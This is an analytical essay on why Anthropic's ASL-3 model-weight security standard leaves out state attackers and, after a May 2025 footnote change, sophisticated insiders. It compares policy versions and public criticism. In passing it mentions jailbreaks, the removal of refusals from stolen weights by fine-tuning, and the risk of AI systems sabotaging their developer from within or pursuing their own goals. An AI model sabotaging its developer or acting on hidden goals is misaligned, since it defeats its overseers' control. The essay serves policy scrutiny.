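# Why AI model weight security standards leave out state attackers: biological risk or what developers could achieve

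## The line between state and non-state attackers, and two explanations for it

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so the companies that build the most capable models guard them closely. Several have published policies that base the required level of security on what a model can do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first issued its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, applies to models that might help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It calls for strong protection against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against a foreign intelligence service that specifically targets Anthropic's weights.

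There are two obvious explanations for why the standards leave out state attackers. A state with its own weapons scientists may have little to gain from a model whose main danger is that it helps beginners. Or a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing the model, whatever the state would do with it.

### What a thief gets

Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well, and the final values are its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on them because they hold the result of everything expensive about a model: the data, the algorithms and the computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less for roughly 750 words. A thief who has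 the weights needs only computers to run the model on and its architecture, or internal layout, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Most of a developer's safeguards are outside the model itself. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, which are separate models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Staff also monitor traffic and patch the system when somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the restrictions. These safeguards run on systems that Anthropic controls, so they don't affect someone who runs stolen weights on other machines.

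One safeguard remains in stolen weights, because developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. But Anthropic accepts that a thief could probably remove the refusals easily by fine-tuning the model. The thief also has unlimited time. Anthropic is concerned about "persistent and unfettered access" because the help that matters for a weapon comes through long, repeated exchanges rather than a single answer. The developer cannot take the model back. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently.

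### How a threshold triggers a standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3. It is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer keep the risk acceptable and a higher standard is required. Each ASL has a deployment standard, which deals with misuse by users, and a security standard, which deals with theft. The security standard for ASL-2, the baseline, aims to stop most opportunistic attackers.

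Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. That means at least a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of improved fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic tests any such model in full, including versions without safety training, on the assumption that the model could be stolen. If the company cannot show that the model is well below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it, move up to ASL-3, and test again to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

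If Anthropic fails to meet the standard, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot find any, it must withdraw the model or, if the failure is one of security, delete the weights. It also must not train models of equal or greater ability until it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic therefore risked these restrictions if it listed an attacker it could not stop.

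Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3. It did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic refers to more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which gives the company time to notice a theft because the weights are so large.

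Two of the thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

- CBRN-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams.

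Both definitions are based on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that someone gains from a model compared with other available tools. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what a person with funding and up to a year, but no expertise, could do with full access to the model against what that person could do with the online resources of 2023. The working test for CBRN-4 is whether the model could bring a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

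CBRN-3 triggered the ASL-3 standards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to trigger ASL-4. On paper, the policy therefore had a point at which a state's gain from a model would call for more security. Below that point, Anthropic left targeted state operations out of its security standard. Its stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to states' ability to do harm.

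Anthropic has since replaced these thresholds. A complete rewrite of its policy took effect in February 2026, according to the version history on its website. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for new kinds. For both, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so the 2025 standard is still the minimum.

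### Who is in scope

A security standard's scope lists the attackers it commits to stopping and those it does not. Anthropic set out the ASL-3 list in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, and excluded more insiders in version 2.2. The list below includes that change.

| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | Broad campaigns that do not target Anthropic in particular | Operations aimed at Anthropic, using new attack methods or recruited insiders |
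| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Employees | Basic insiders | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised |

Security engineers call the new attack methods novel attack chains, meaning previously unseen sequences of steps that lead from a first foothold to the target. The ten or so excluded groups can build them from zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor has not yet found or fixed.

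In the last row, "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access rather than skill. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with routine access therefore counts as sophisticated even with no talent for espionage. An insider with neither kind of access is basic, even if they are a skilled hacker.

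"State versus non-state" is therefore only shorthand. The line runs through all three rows of the table: some state activity is in scope, while some non-state groups are out, as are employees with no connection to any government. The excluded attackers are all either very good at getting in or already inside. The list doesn't mention their knowledge of pathogens, even though the threshold behind it is about weapons. This is a reason to suspect that the line reflects what developers could achieve rather than biological risk, but it is hardly proof. Security standards normally classify attackers by how they attack, and an organisation that can mount a first-rate cyber operation may well be able to pay for first-rate scientists too.

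RAND's report has the scale that people in the field most often use for attackers of this kind. It defines five security levels by the operations that a system at each level can likely thwart:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders.
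- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable attackers as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND calls operations of that class challenging to defend against, which understates the difficulty.

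Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 come from different schemes, but Anthropic's line falls roughly where RAND's SL3 ends and SL4 begins. One clear difference is that RAND counts defence against insiders as a central aim of SL3, whereas Anthropic leaves out insiders who can reach the weights.

RAND's levels rank attackers by how hard they are to stop, and the CBRN thresholds rank models by whom they would help. States tend to be the hardest attackers to stop, and they probably have the least need for novice-level help with weapons. Either consideration could explain a line between state and non-state attackers, so it is difficult to tell from the line alone which one produced it.

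### The risk explanation and the achievability explanation

According to the risk explanation, Anthropic left states out because theft by them would add little biological danger. A model at CBRN-3 is dangerous because it increases the number of people who could make a weapon. A state with a competent programme could already make one, so keeping the model from it adds little safety. The weak step is inferring biological skill from hacking skill, because a government can have excellent hackers and mediocre virologists. A state might also lose control of what it stole, or pass it on to somebody who needs the help more.

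If this reasoning set the line, the line should move with evidence about uplift. If testers found that a new model gave real help to trained weapons scientists, states should come into scope, whether or not the company was ready for them. The judgment would also need retesting as models improve, because it depends on what a particular model adds and the next release may add more. It should also include an estimate of the residual risk, the danger that remains once the required safeguards are in place. Anyone who leaves an attacker out because the danger is small should have at least a rough figure in mind for how likely the theft is and how much harm would follow.

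The achievability explanation is that Anthropic left states out because developers could not stop them in time, or could not do so without sacrifices they were unwilling to make. This could mean that nobody knows how to stop them, that it can't be done before the next model is ready, or that a company could do it by slowing its research and isolating its computers but is unwilling to. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had a clear motive to leave states out. If targeted state operations had been in scope, and Anthropic had been unable to stop them or find an equivalent interim measure, its own rules would have barred it from deploying the model or training a better one.

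If the line depends on what the company can achieve, it should move with security readiness. The standard would cover more attackers when the company hired more security staff or got a new control working, and fewer when a control proved impractical, even if nothing new had been learned about biological risk. The line should also be the same for different threats, since a company's ability to stop an intruder hardly depends on what the intruder wants the model for. In version 2.2, the ASL-3 Security Standard also applied at a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A state that has no use for beginner's help with pathogens might find such a model very useful. But a company can choose the same standard for different reasons in two cases, so the shared line is weaker evidence for this explanation than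 it may seem.

If the standards were limited by what developers could achieve, we would also expect higher tiers to stay undefined, because it is awkward to specify a defence that nobody knows how to build. Version 2.2 fits this prediction. In it, Anthropic said the ASL-4 Security Standard was meant to protect against theft by state-level attackers, but left its contents to a future update. That omission may instead reflect Anthropic's general position that it could not foresee the right measures for models far beyond the current ones.

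Both explanations could be true. If states would gain little and no developer could stop them anyway, either fact is enough to leave them out, and different people at the company may have agreed to the same sentence for different reasons. The explanations predict different outcomes only when one of the facts changes. If a model began to help state programmes while security lagged behind, the risk explanation implies that the company would bring states into scope and have to pause, while the achievability explanation implies that it would still leave them out. If security against states became easy to achieve while their gain stayed small, the company would have a reason to include them only under the achievability explanation. Changes to the line over time are therefore better evidence of which explanation is right than its position in any one year.

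Anthropic's reason for drawing the line does not settle whether the line is a good one. A company might leave states out only because it cannot stop them, and this could turn out to be harmless because states have no use for the model. It might also leave them out because of an honest assessment of the biological risk, which the next model could make obsolete. The company would then have to choose between building defences it does not have and accepting a danger it had said was not there.

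## What Anthropic's policy gave as its reason

From September 2023 to March 2025, Anthropic always gave risk as its reason for leaving most state attacks to a higher standard. It expected models to become dangerous in other attackers' hands first. But it worded that reason differently in 2023 and 2024, and other parts of the same documents better fit the explanation that the standard was limited by what developers could achieve.

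### Version 1.0: some defence against states

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would harden its security so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not steal them "without significant expense". An appendix describes this goal more loosely as "some defense against state-level attackers". Both phrases are imprecise. Anthropic named no sum, and an expense that is significant for a criminal gang may be small for an intelligence service. Still, the promise applied to all states, including any that had singled out Anthropic.

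Anthropic's policy gave its reason for requiring less security against states in its definition of an ASL-3 model. Such a model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe by spreading dangerous abilities to more people, lowering costs or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic expected AI to raise this risk first through non-state attackers. In a footnote, it excluded about ten non-state groups from that category because they had state-level resources or backing. It said it would consider "at higher ASLs" how to avoid making those groups and states more destructive.

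This is a claim about timing. Anthropic did not say that states had nothing to gain, and when it announced the policy, it gave "use by terrorists or state actors to create bioweapons" as an example of misuse (Anthropic, 2023). It also did not say in the footnote that states were too hard to stop.

Anthropic came close to saying so a few pages later. Its sketch of what ASL-4 might involve said that theft should be prohibitively costly for states, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. It mentioned secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, and software protection fit for top-secret material. Anthropic guessed that this would take new security research and several years of planning, yet it thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter within a year or two. If it had put full protection against states into ASL-3, it would have expected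 to either break the rule or pause development to meet it.

That is good evidence that Anthropic knew about the difficulty in 2023, but not that the difficulty determined what the standard covered. In the same document, the company accepted that higher levels might need technical breakthroughs and promised to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to secure them. So it was willing, at least in writing, to set requirements it could not yet meet.

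Anthropic also consulted the people writing RAND's report when it drew up its 2023 security measures. RAND ranks attackers by how hard they are to stop, so the consultation may explain why Anthropic's cutoff matches a point on a security scale so closely. It doesn't explain why Anthropic chose that point.

### Version 2.0: the "further testing" clause

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the promise about expense. Anthropic now aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers and introduced a list of which attackers were in and out of scope. Anthropic excluded states that targeted the company, along with the ten or so well-resourced groups. The reason it gave was that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

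This appears to be the risk explanation, since it doesn't mention cost or difficulty. It also fits the new threshold for weapons, because it makes sense to worry less about experts if the danger comes from beginners. In 2023 Anthropic's threshold was any substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. In 2024 it became significant help to people with basic technical training, and Anthropic explained that a model giving such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage.

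But the clause is a forecast that states would gain little from an ASL-3 model, rather than a test result. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, so the company had no ASL-3 model to test. It had also not yet written the thresholds for the further test.

A more charitable reading, and probably the better one, is that "should confirm" describes a condition. Anthropic would keep a model at ASL-3 only after testing had shown that states would gain little, and a model that failed would move up to a standard that covered states. The exclusion would then apply only to models that had passed. This reading makes the clause coherent, but the case for the exclusion depends entirely on the test.

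The clause covers only the attackers' own ability to do harm. It leaves out the beginners who might get the weights if a state passed them on or lost them, and no test of a model could settle that part of the risk. States have reasons to guard what they steal, and perhaps they would nearly always do so. To find out, Anthropic would have to study how governments behave and how well they protect stolen software, but it offered no estimate of either.

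In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic put "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope but committed to improving its protections against insiders as part of its preparations for ASL-4. The footnote doesn't separately claim that such insiders would gain little, so the exclusion reads more like a note about unfinished work.

### Was the 2024 text weaker?

Anthropic's change log describes the new list of attackers as a clarification. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), one commenter doubted that Anthropic would keep its original security commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, then compared the old and new texts. At first he found the new standard vaguer. Anthropic had dropped many specific measures and had never published the fuller list it promised to release after RAND's report came out.

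Another commenter replied that the new text was much more specific about which attackers the company had to defend against. Stein-Perlman came to think it made little sense to fix exact measures in advance. SaferAI, an organisation, had called the new policy weaker and vaguer. Asked about a claim by someone there, Stein-Perlman said the ASL-3 security standard had not become weaker, "but both old and new are quite vague".

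That seems right for the standard as a whole, but not for states. In 2023 Anthropic promised that any state would face significant expense, but in 2024 it promised nothing about a state that targeted the company. In practice the difference may be small, since a company that can keep out organised crime has also made a spy agency's work harder. But the 2024 promise is narrower, so "clarified" understates the change. The word fits the ten or so non-state groups better, because Anthropic had already set them apart in 2023.

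Two Anthropic employees joined the discussion, but neither addressed the list of attackers. One, from the team that stress-tests the company's alignment work, defended the testing schedule. The other argued that no outside organisation could yet carry out the kind of audit Stein-Perlman wanted.

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a non-binding description of its security plans. The plans included decoy model weights to catch intruders, simulated attacks through insiders and software suppliers, and a security team with experience of "APT defense". APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for patient, often state-backed intruders. So Anthropic was preparing for some of the attackers it had declined to promise to stop. This is consistent with Anthropic wanting protection against states but not being ready to guarantee it, though any company with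 valuable secrets might do the same.

### How the follow-up test was meant to work

Whenever Anthropic moved a model up to ASL-3, it also had to test the model against the thresholds for ASL-4, the standard meant to protect against states. Version 2.0 of the policy did not define those thresholds. Anthropic said only that it was working on them and would assess models against them before deployment. Version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), added a threshold called CBRN-4 less than two months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a state's weapons programme, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers.

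The CBRN-4 threshold is the strongest support in these texts for the risk explanation. Under it, Anthropic's security standard would have to cover state attackers if a state could gain enough from a model, whether or not the company was ready. Anthropic would not have needed to set this condition if it had only wanted an excuse for leaving states out.

The test still doesn't match the claim it was supposed to confirm. Anthropic had said that the model would not "meaningfully" add to the excluded attackers' ability to do harm, while CBRN-4 requires a "substantial" gain. The difference may be unintentional, but as written, a model could meaningfully help a state's weapons scientists and still pass the test.

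A larger gap concerns states without weapons scientists. CBRN-4 is about programmes that already have expert teams, and its working definition starts from people with the skills of new PhD biologists. A government with first-rate hackers but no such team is closer to the beginner in CBRN-3, though with far more money, and a CBRN-3 model by definition gives such beginners significant help. A good result on the CBRN-4 test would therefore be weak evidence about how much a model could help this government, or a well-funded non-state group that can develop its own zero-days but employs no virologists.

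Anthropic left some headroom in its tests in case someone stole a model and improved it. But the headroom was for "widely accessible" techniques, which Anthropic defined as those available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The attackers excluded from the security standard are the ones most likely to have more than that. A state with its own AI laboratory might get considerably more out of stolen weights than Anthropic's default assumptions allowed for. Anthropic also said it would consider the resources of realistic attackers, so a careful tester could have covered this case.

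### The same standard for a different threat

Anthropic's other main threshold concerned AI research and development, not weapons. Anthropic feared that AI progress would become too fast and unpredictable to manage. Between October 2024 and March 2025, it changed the security level it attached to this threshold.

| Ability of the model | Security in version 2.0 (October 2024) | Security in version 2.1 (March 2025) |
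|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make CBRN weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a state's CBRN weapons programme | No threshold yet | ASL-4 expected |
| Do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | At least ASL-3, with protection against states expected | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-3, with protection against states especially likely | At least ASL-4 |

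Version 2.0 put the two research abilities under a single threshold. Anthropic expected this threshold to require protection against state-level theft, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. It wrote in the version's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), that models with such abilities would need elevated security, "potentially ASL-4 or higher". Version 2.1 split the threshold in two. AI R&D-5, which covered dramatic acceleration, still called for protection against states. AI R&D-4, which covered the ability to do a junior researcher's work, now needed only the ASL-3 Security Standard for protection against theft. It also required a written argument that Anthropic had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

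In the change log for version 2.1, Anthropic said it had separated the two levels and added detail about the safeguards. It did not explain why it no longer expected a model that could replace a junior researcher to need protection against states.

The "further testing" clause creates a problem for the risk explanation, because it belongs to the ASL-3 Security Standard and so applies whichever threshold triggers that standard. Anthropic was in effect also predicting that a model able to replace one of its junior researchers would not meaningfully add to a state's ability to do harm. The usual argument about weapons doesn't support that prediction, and a state that stole the weights could run as many copies of the model as its computers allow. In 2023 Anthropic itself had suggested that one possible sign of an ASL-4 model was that its weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development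 program".

The follow-up test on this side was AI R&D-5, which set a very high threshold. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. It put that average at a 35-fold rise in effective compute each year, so two years of progress would be 35 times 35, or roughly a thousandfold rise. A model could greatly help a rival state's AI programme before it reached that point, and under version 2.1 Anthropic would not have had to protect the model from that state.

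Anthropic might reply that the danger lies in the acceleration, and that a supply of junior researchers falls well short of it. That would be a reasonable judgment about risk, but Anthropic didn't publish that argument, and there is a more mundane explanation. Anthropic had written out the contents of only two security standards, ASL-2 and ASL-3. If a threshold seemed close and ASL-2 was clearly too weak for it, ASL-3 was the only other standard available.

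By version 2.1, Anthropic had defined the thresholds that would trigger ASL-4 (CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5), but not yet what ASL-4 would require. It also dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. Anthropic said this commitment added needless complexity because thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that reached it. That deadline allowed the company to put off specifying a defence against states until a model was about to need one, even though it had estimated in 2023 that building such a defence would take years.

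### What "achievable" tells us

In both version 2.0 and version 2.1, just above the table of thresholds, Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models. It believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and wanted the whole industry to adopt them. In the introduction, it used the word "exportable" for this aim and described the policy as a proof of concept that other companies could follow. So Anthropic considered whether companies could meet the standards. Few other AI companies would have copied a standard that required the security of an intelligence agency.

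This sentence is limited evidence that Anthropic based its standard on what developers could achieve. It is about the safeguards as a whole and does not mention states. Anyone who writes a binding rule should want people to be able to follow it, which doesn't mean they chose the rule because it was easy. The wording is also loose enough that "sufficient investment and advance planning" could include years of planning and new research, in which case even the ASL-4 defences that Anthropic sketched in 2023 were achievable.

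In the same documents, Anthropic said it expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Stein-Perlman noticed that the company had already estimated its share at around 8 percent in May 2024. If both figures are right, Anthropic set the standard at a level of effort it was already making. The same percentage would still mean many more people as the company grew, and headcount is a crude measure of security. But the match would be an unlikely coincidence if Anthropic had set the standard by working out what it would take to remove the danger.

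### Reading a motive from a policy

Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The text therefore records what several people were willing to have the company held to. It can rule out some explanations of why the standard leaves out state attackers. For example, Anthropic did not ignore what states might gain from its models, because it wrote a threshold about that.

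The clause cannot show how much each consideration mattered. Suppose Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they could not stop a determined state, and also believed that a state would gain little. They would naturally publish the second reason, which is reassuring, and keep quiet about the first, which is embarrassing and might interest attackers. The clause would then read just as it does now, so the lack of any mention of the difficulty of stopping a state is weak evidence that this difficulty played no part.

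Changes to the policy's text are more informative. If risk determined which attackers the policy covered, that coverage should change only when Anthropic learned something about risk. Anthropic publicly cited no new finding about states when it narrowed its promise on them in October 2024, or when it stopped expecting protection against states for AI R&D-4 five months later. It may have had such findings, since it keeps some of its work on weapons confidential.

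## The May 2025 change to the insider exclusion

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard again on 14 May 2025, this time giving reasons. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect that day, reworded a footnote about employees who might steal model weights. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a report for TIME, Perrigo called the launch the policy's "first real test".

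### From "most" insider risk to "basic" insider risk

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls "to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

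The old footnote excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, while the new one excludes any insider who has either access to those systems or a link to a state.

| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights, no link to a state | In scope | In scope |
| Access to those systems, no link to a state | In scope | Out of scope |
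| No such access, but working for a state | In scope unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| Highly sophisticated and working for a state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The change is smaller than it looks for employees working for a state, because the main text of both versions already excluded targeted state operations, including those that recruit insiders. The larger change is for an engineer with no link to any government who might steal the weights for money or out of a grudge.

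In its version history, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The edit was short, but the main text still lists "internal employees" as in scope, so anyone who skips the footnote will miss that the standard excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the change separately for each threshold that triggers the standard, in the changelog at the end of version 2.2. For CBRN-3, it said the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably) than through theft. It thought the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

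This is a different version of the risk explanation from the one Anthropic used for states, which it had predicted would gain little from the model. That would have been hard to say about its own engineers, because most of them presumably have technical training but no expertise in pathogens, and CBRN-3 is about people with that background. Anthropic instead based its argument on how many of them there are.

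Some of Anthropic's earlier work supports this argument. In its activation report, Anthropic said that biosecurity experts supported its concern about long, repeated exchanges, and it therefore concentrated its safeguards for users on universal jailbreaks. But the argument is based on the number of people who might steal the weights and leaves out those they might supply. One employee who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic aims to patch a jailbreak within days or weeks.

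The argument for the other threshold, AI R&D-4, is harder to follow. Anthropic said the dangers there "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and come from AI systems that sabotage the company from within. Yet the only security standard it required there was ASL-3, which is about theft. Some of the same controls might also restrain a misbehaving model, but that isn't the standard's stated purpose. Anthropic therefore needed another reason, either to require the standard if theft matters little at this threshold, or to exclude the employees who could most easily steal the weights if theft does matter. Seven months earlier, it had expected this threshold to require protection against theft by states.

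### How many people the exclusion covers

The main public criticism came the day after the launch, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees it covered or what "systems that process model weights" meant. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a high proportion of the technical staff.

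Anthropic's access controls make this concern more serious. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and grant only temporary access. By the launch, employees needed a physical security key, a justification, and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. This should reduce the number of people with access at any moment, but the new footnote also excludes everyone who can request access, so the excluded group can stay large.

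The definition of an insider was still in dispute six months later. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic had not secured its weights against staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extended to all its cloud deployments. According to Habryka, Clinton then added that the May change addressed the concern, which suggested that the policy counted some people at other companies as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disputed the scale. He had understood "insiders" to mean people with authorised access to weights, but did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

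Habryka's figures are an outsider's guesses. But Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that few employees could steal a model, and six months later its own staff were unsure who the definition covered.

### Hacked accounts and bribed engineers

Greenblatt also argued that the change weakens protection against attackers who are still in scope. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using their access. If Anthropic could not stop an engineer from taking the weights, Greenblatt doubted it could be "highly protected" against a gang that had taken over the engineer's account.

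This is a good objection, but an intruder with a hacked account lacks some of what a dishonest employee has. An intruder on an engineer's laptop does not have the physical key and may not know which requests would look normal to the colleague who approves them. Anthropic also blocks unapproved software on employees' devices, which makes the initial break-in harder. So the company could stop many account thieves without being able to stop a determined engineer. However, a patient intruder could wait until the real employee had been granted access and then use the open session. Defending against that attack is much more like defending against a dishonest employee.

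The policy also does not specify which rule applies when a group that is in scope works through an engineer who is not. For example, a criminal gang might bribe an engineer with access to the weights, or a rival company's spies might recruit one. Anthropic's activation report lists "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among the methods it considered. But if the insider exclusion takes priority, any group in scope could get around the standard by bribing, recruiting or coercing an employee with access.

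Greenblatt's other practical point was that the change weakens accountability. Employees who understand security can judge their company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the company no longer aims to stop them, finding that they could do so easily does not show that it has broken a promise, so they have less basis for a complaint.

### Had Anthropic met the old standard?

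Although Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, its policy required the full standard as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's defences at that point met the new standard but not the old one, and asked why the company would otherwise have changed it. If so, Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy before 14 May.

Greenblatt also suggested ways in which Anthropic could have stayed within its rules:

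- It may have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep. For example, it could have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A late security assessment may have found a weakness, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy.
- It may have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped not, since that would have been at most eight days before the release.

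The policy allowed interim measures, and Anthropic gave the example of keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. Those measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the standard, but a change to the policy did not. The policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems. Anthropic did not use that clause and relied on its argument about risk.

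The first two explanations would clear Anthropic of a breach, but they would do little to support the risk explanation. In both, the company lowered the standard because the old one was too expensive or because its defences fell short, which is the achievability explanation.

The timing also has a more favourable explanation. People have little reason to check each phrase of a standard against the actual systems until the standard applies. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next model, and during that work its staff might have noticed that the footnote went further than their threat analysis required. This would explain the date without any failure of security. It explains less well why Anthropic kept the old footnote when it revised the policy six weeks earlier, on 31 March, since the thresholds were the same then and the reasons in the changelog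 would have been just as good.

### The Obsolete report and Anthropic's reply

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the company for dropping a different promise, its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The criticism appeared in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. Anthropic had now ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 without having published what that standard would require. This omission is more relevant to state attackers than the insider footnote is.

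An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally also promised tests to give warning that a model was approaching those thresholds.

Lovely had also asked what a commitment means if a company can drop it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", saying that changes went through a defined process that ended with the board, but did not say what would justify a change. Even with this process in place, Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first applied.

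*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* did not cover the insider change. When a commenter raised it under a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely called it "a more significant walkback". Both Lovely and Greenblatt used the word "quietly", which is only partly fair. Anthropic listed the change on its website, explained it and published a marked-up copy of the policy. But it did not draw attention to the change, and the phrase "minor revision" would not have encouraged many people to look.

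### What the timing supports

The May change supports the explanation based on what developers could achieve better than anything in the earlier versions of the policy. Anthropic narrowed its promise just before it had to keep it, and it cited no new finding about biological risk. It was also still working on the threat it had just excluded. In its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would continue to improve. In the activation report, Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 percent the standard was expected to need.

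None of this proves that Anthropic had failed to meet the old standard. Every large company has exceptions to its security controls, and a company can keep improving a defence it does not strictly need. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which controls were working on 13 May and whether Anthropic's own assessors thought they satisfied the old footnote. Anthropic's public report lists controls but does not give the date each one started working. It mentions earlier outside audits that led to "important suggestions" for improving the design, but does not describe those suggestions.

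A line based on what a company can achieve may still be reasonable. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters less at CBRN-3, despite a concern that stolen weights could spread, but thought the standard was much too weak for AI research. On Greenblatt's reading, Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until AI had made its research about five times faster. Greenblatt also thought that a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 would not matter much in itself, and that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

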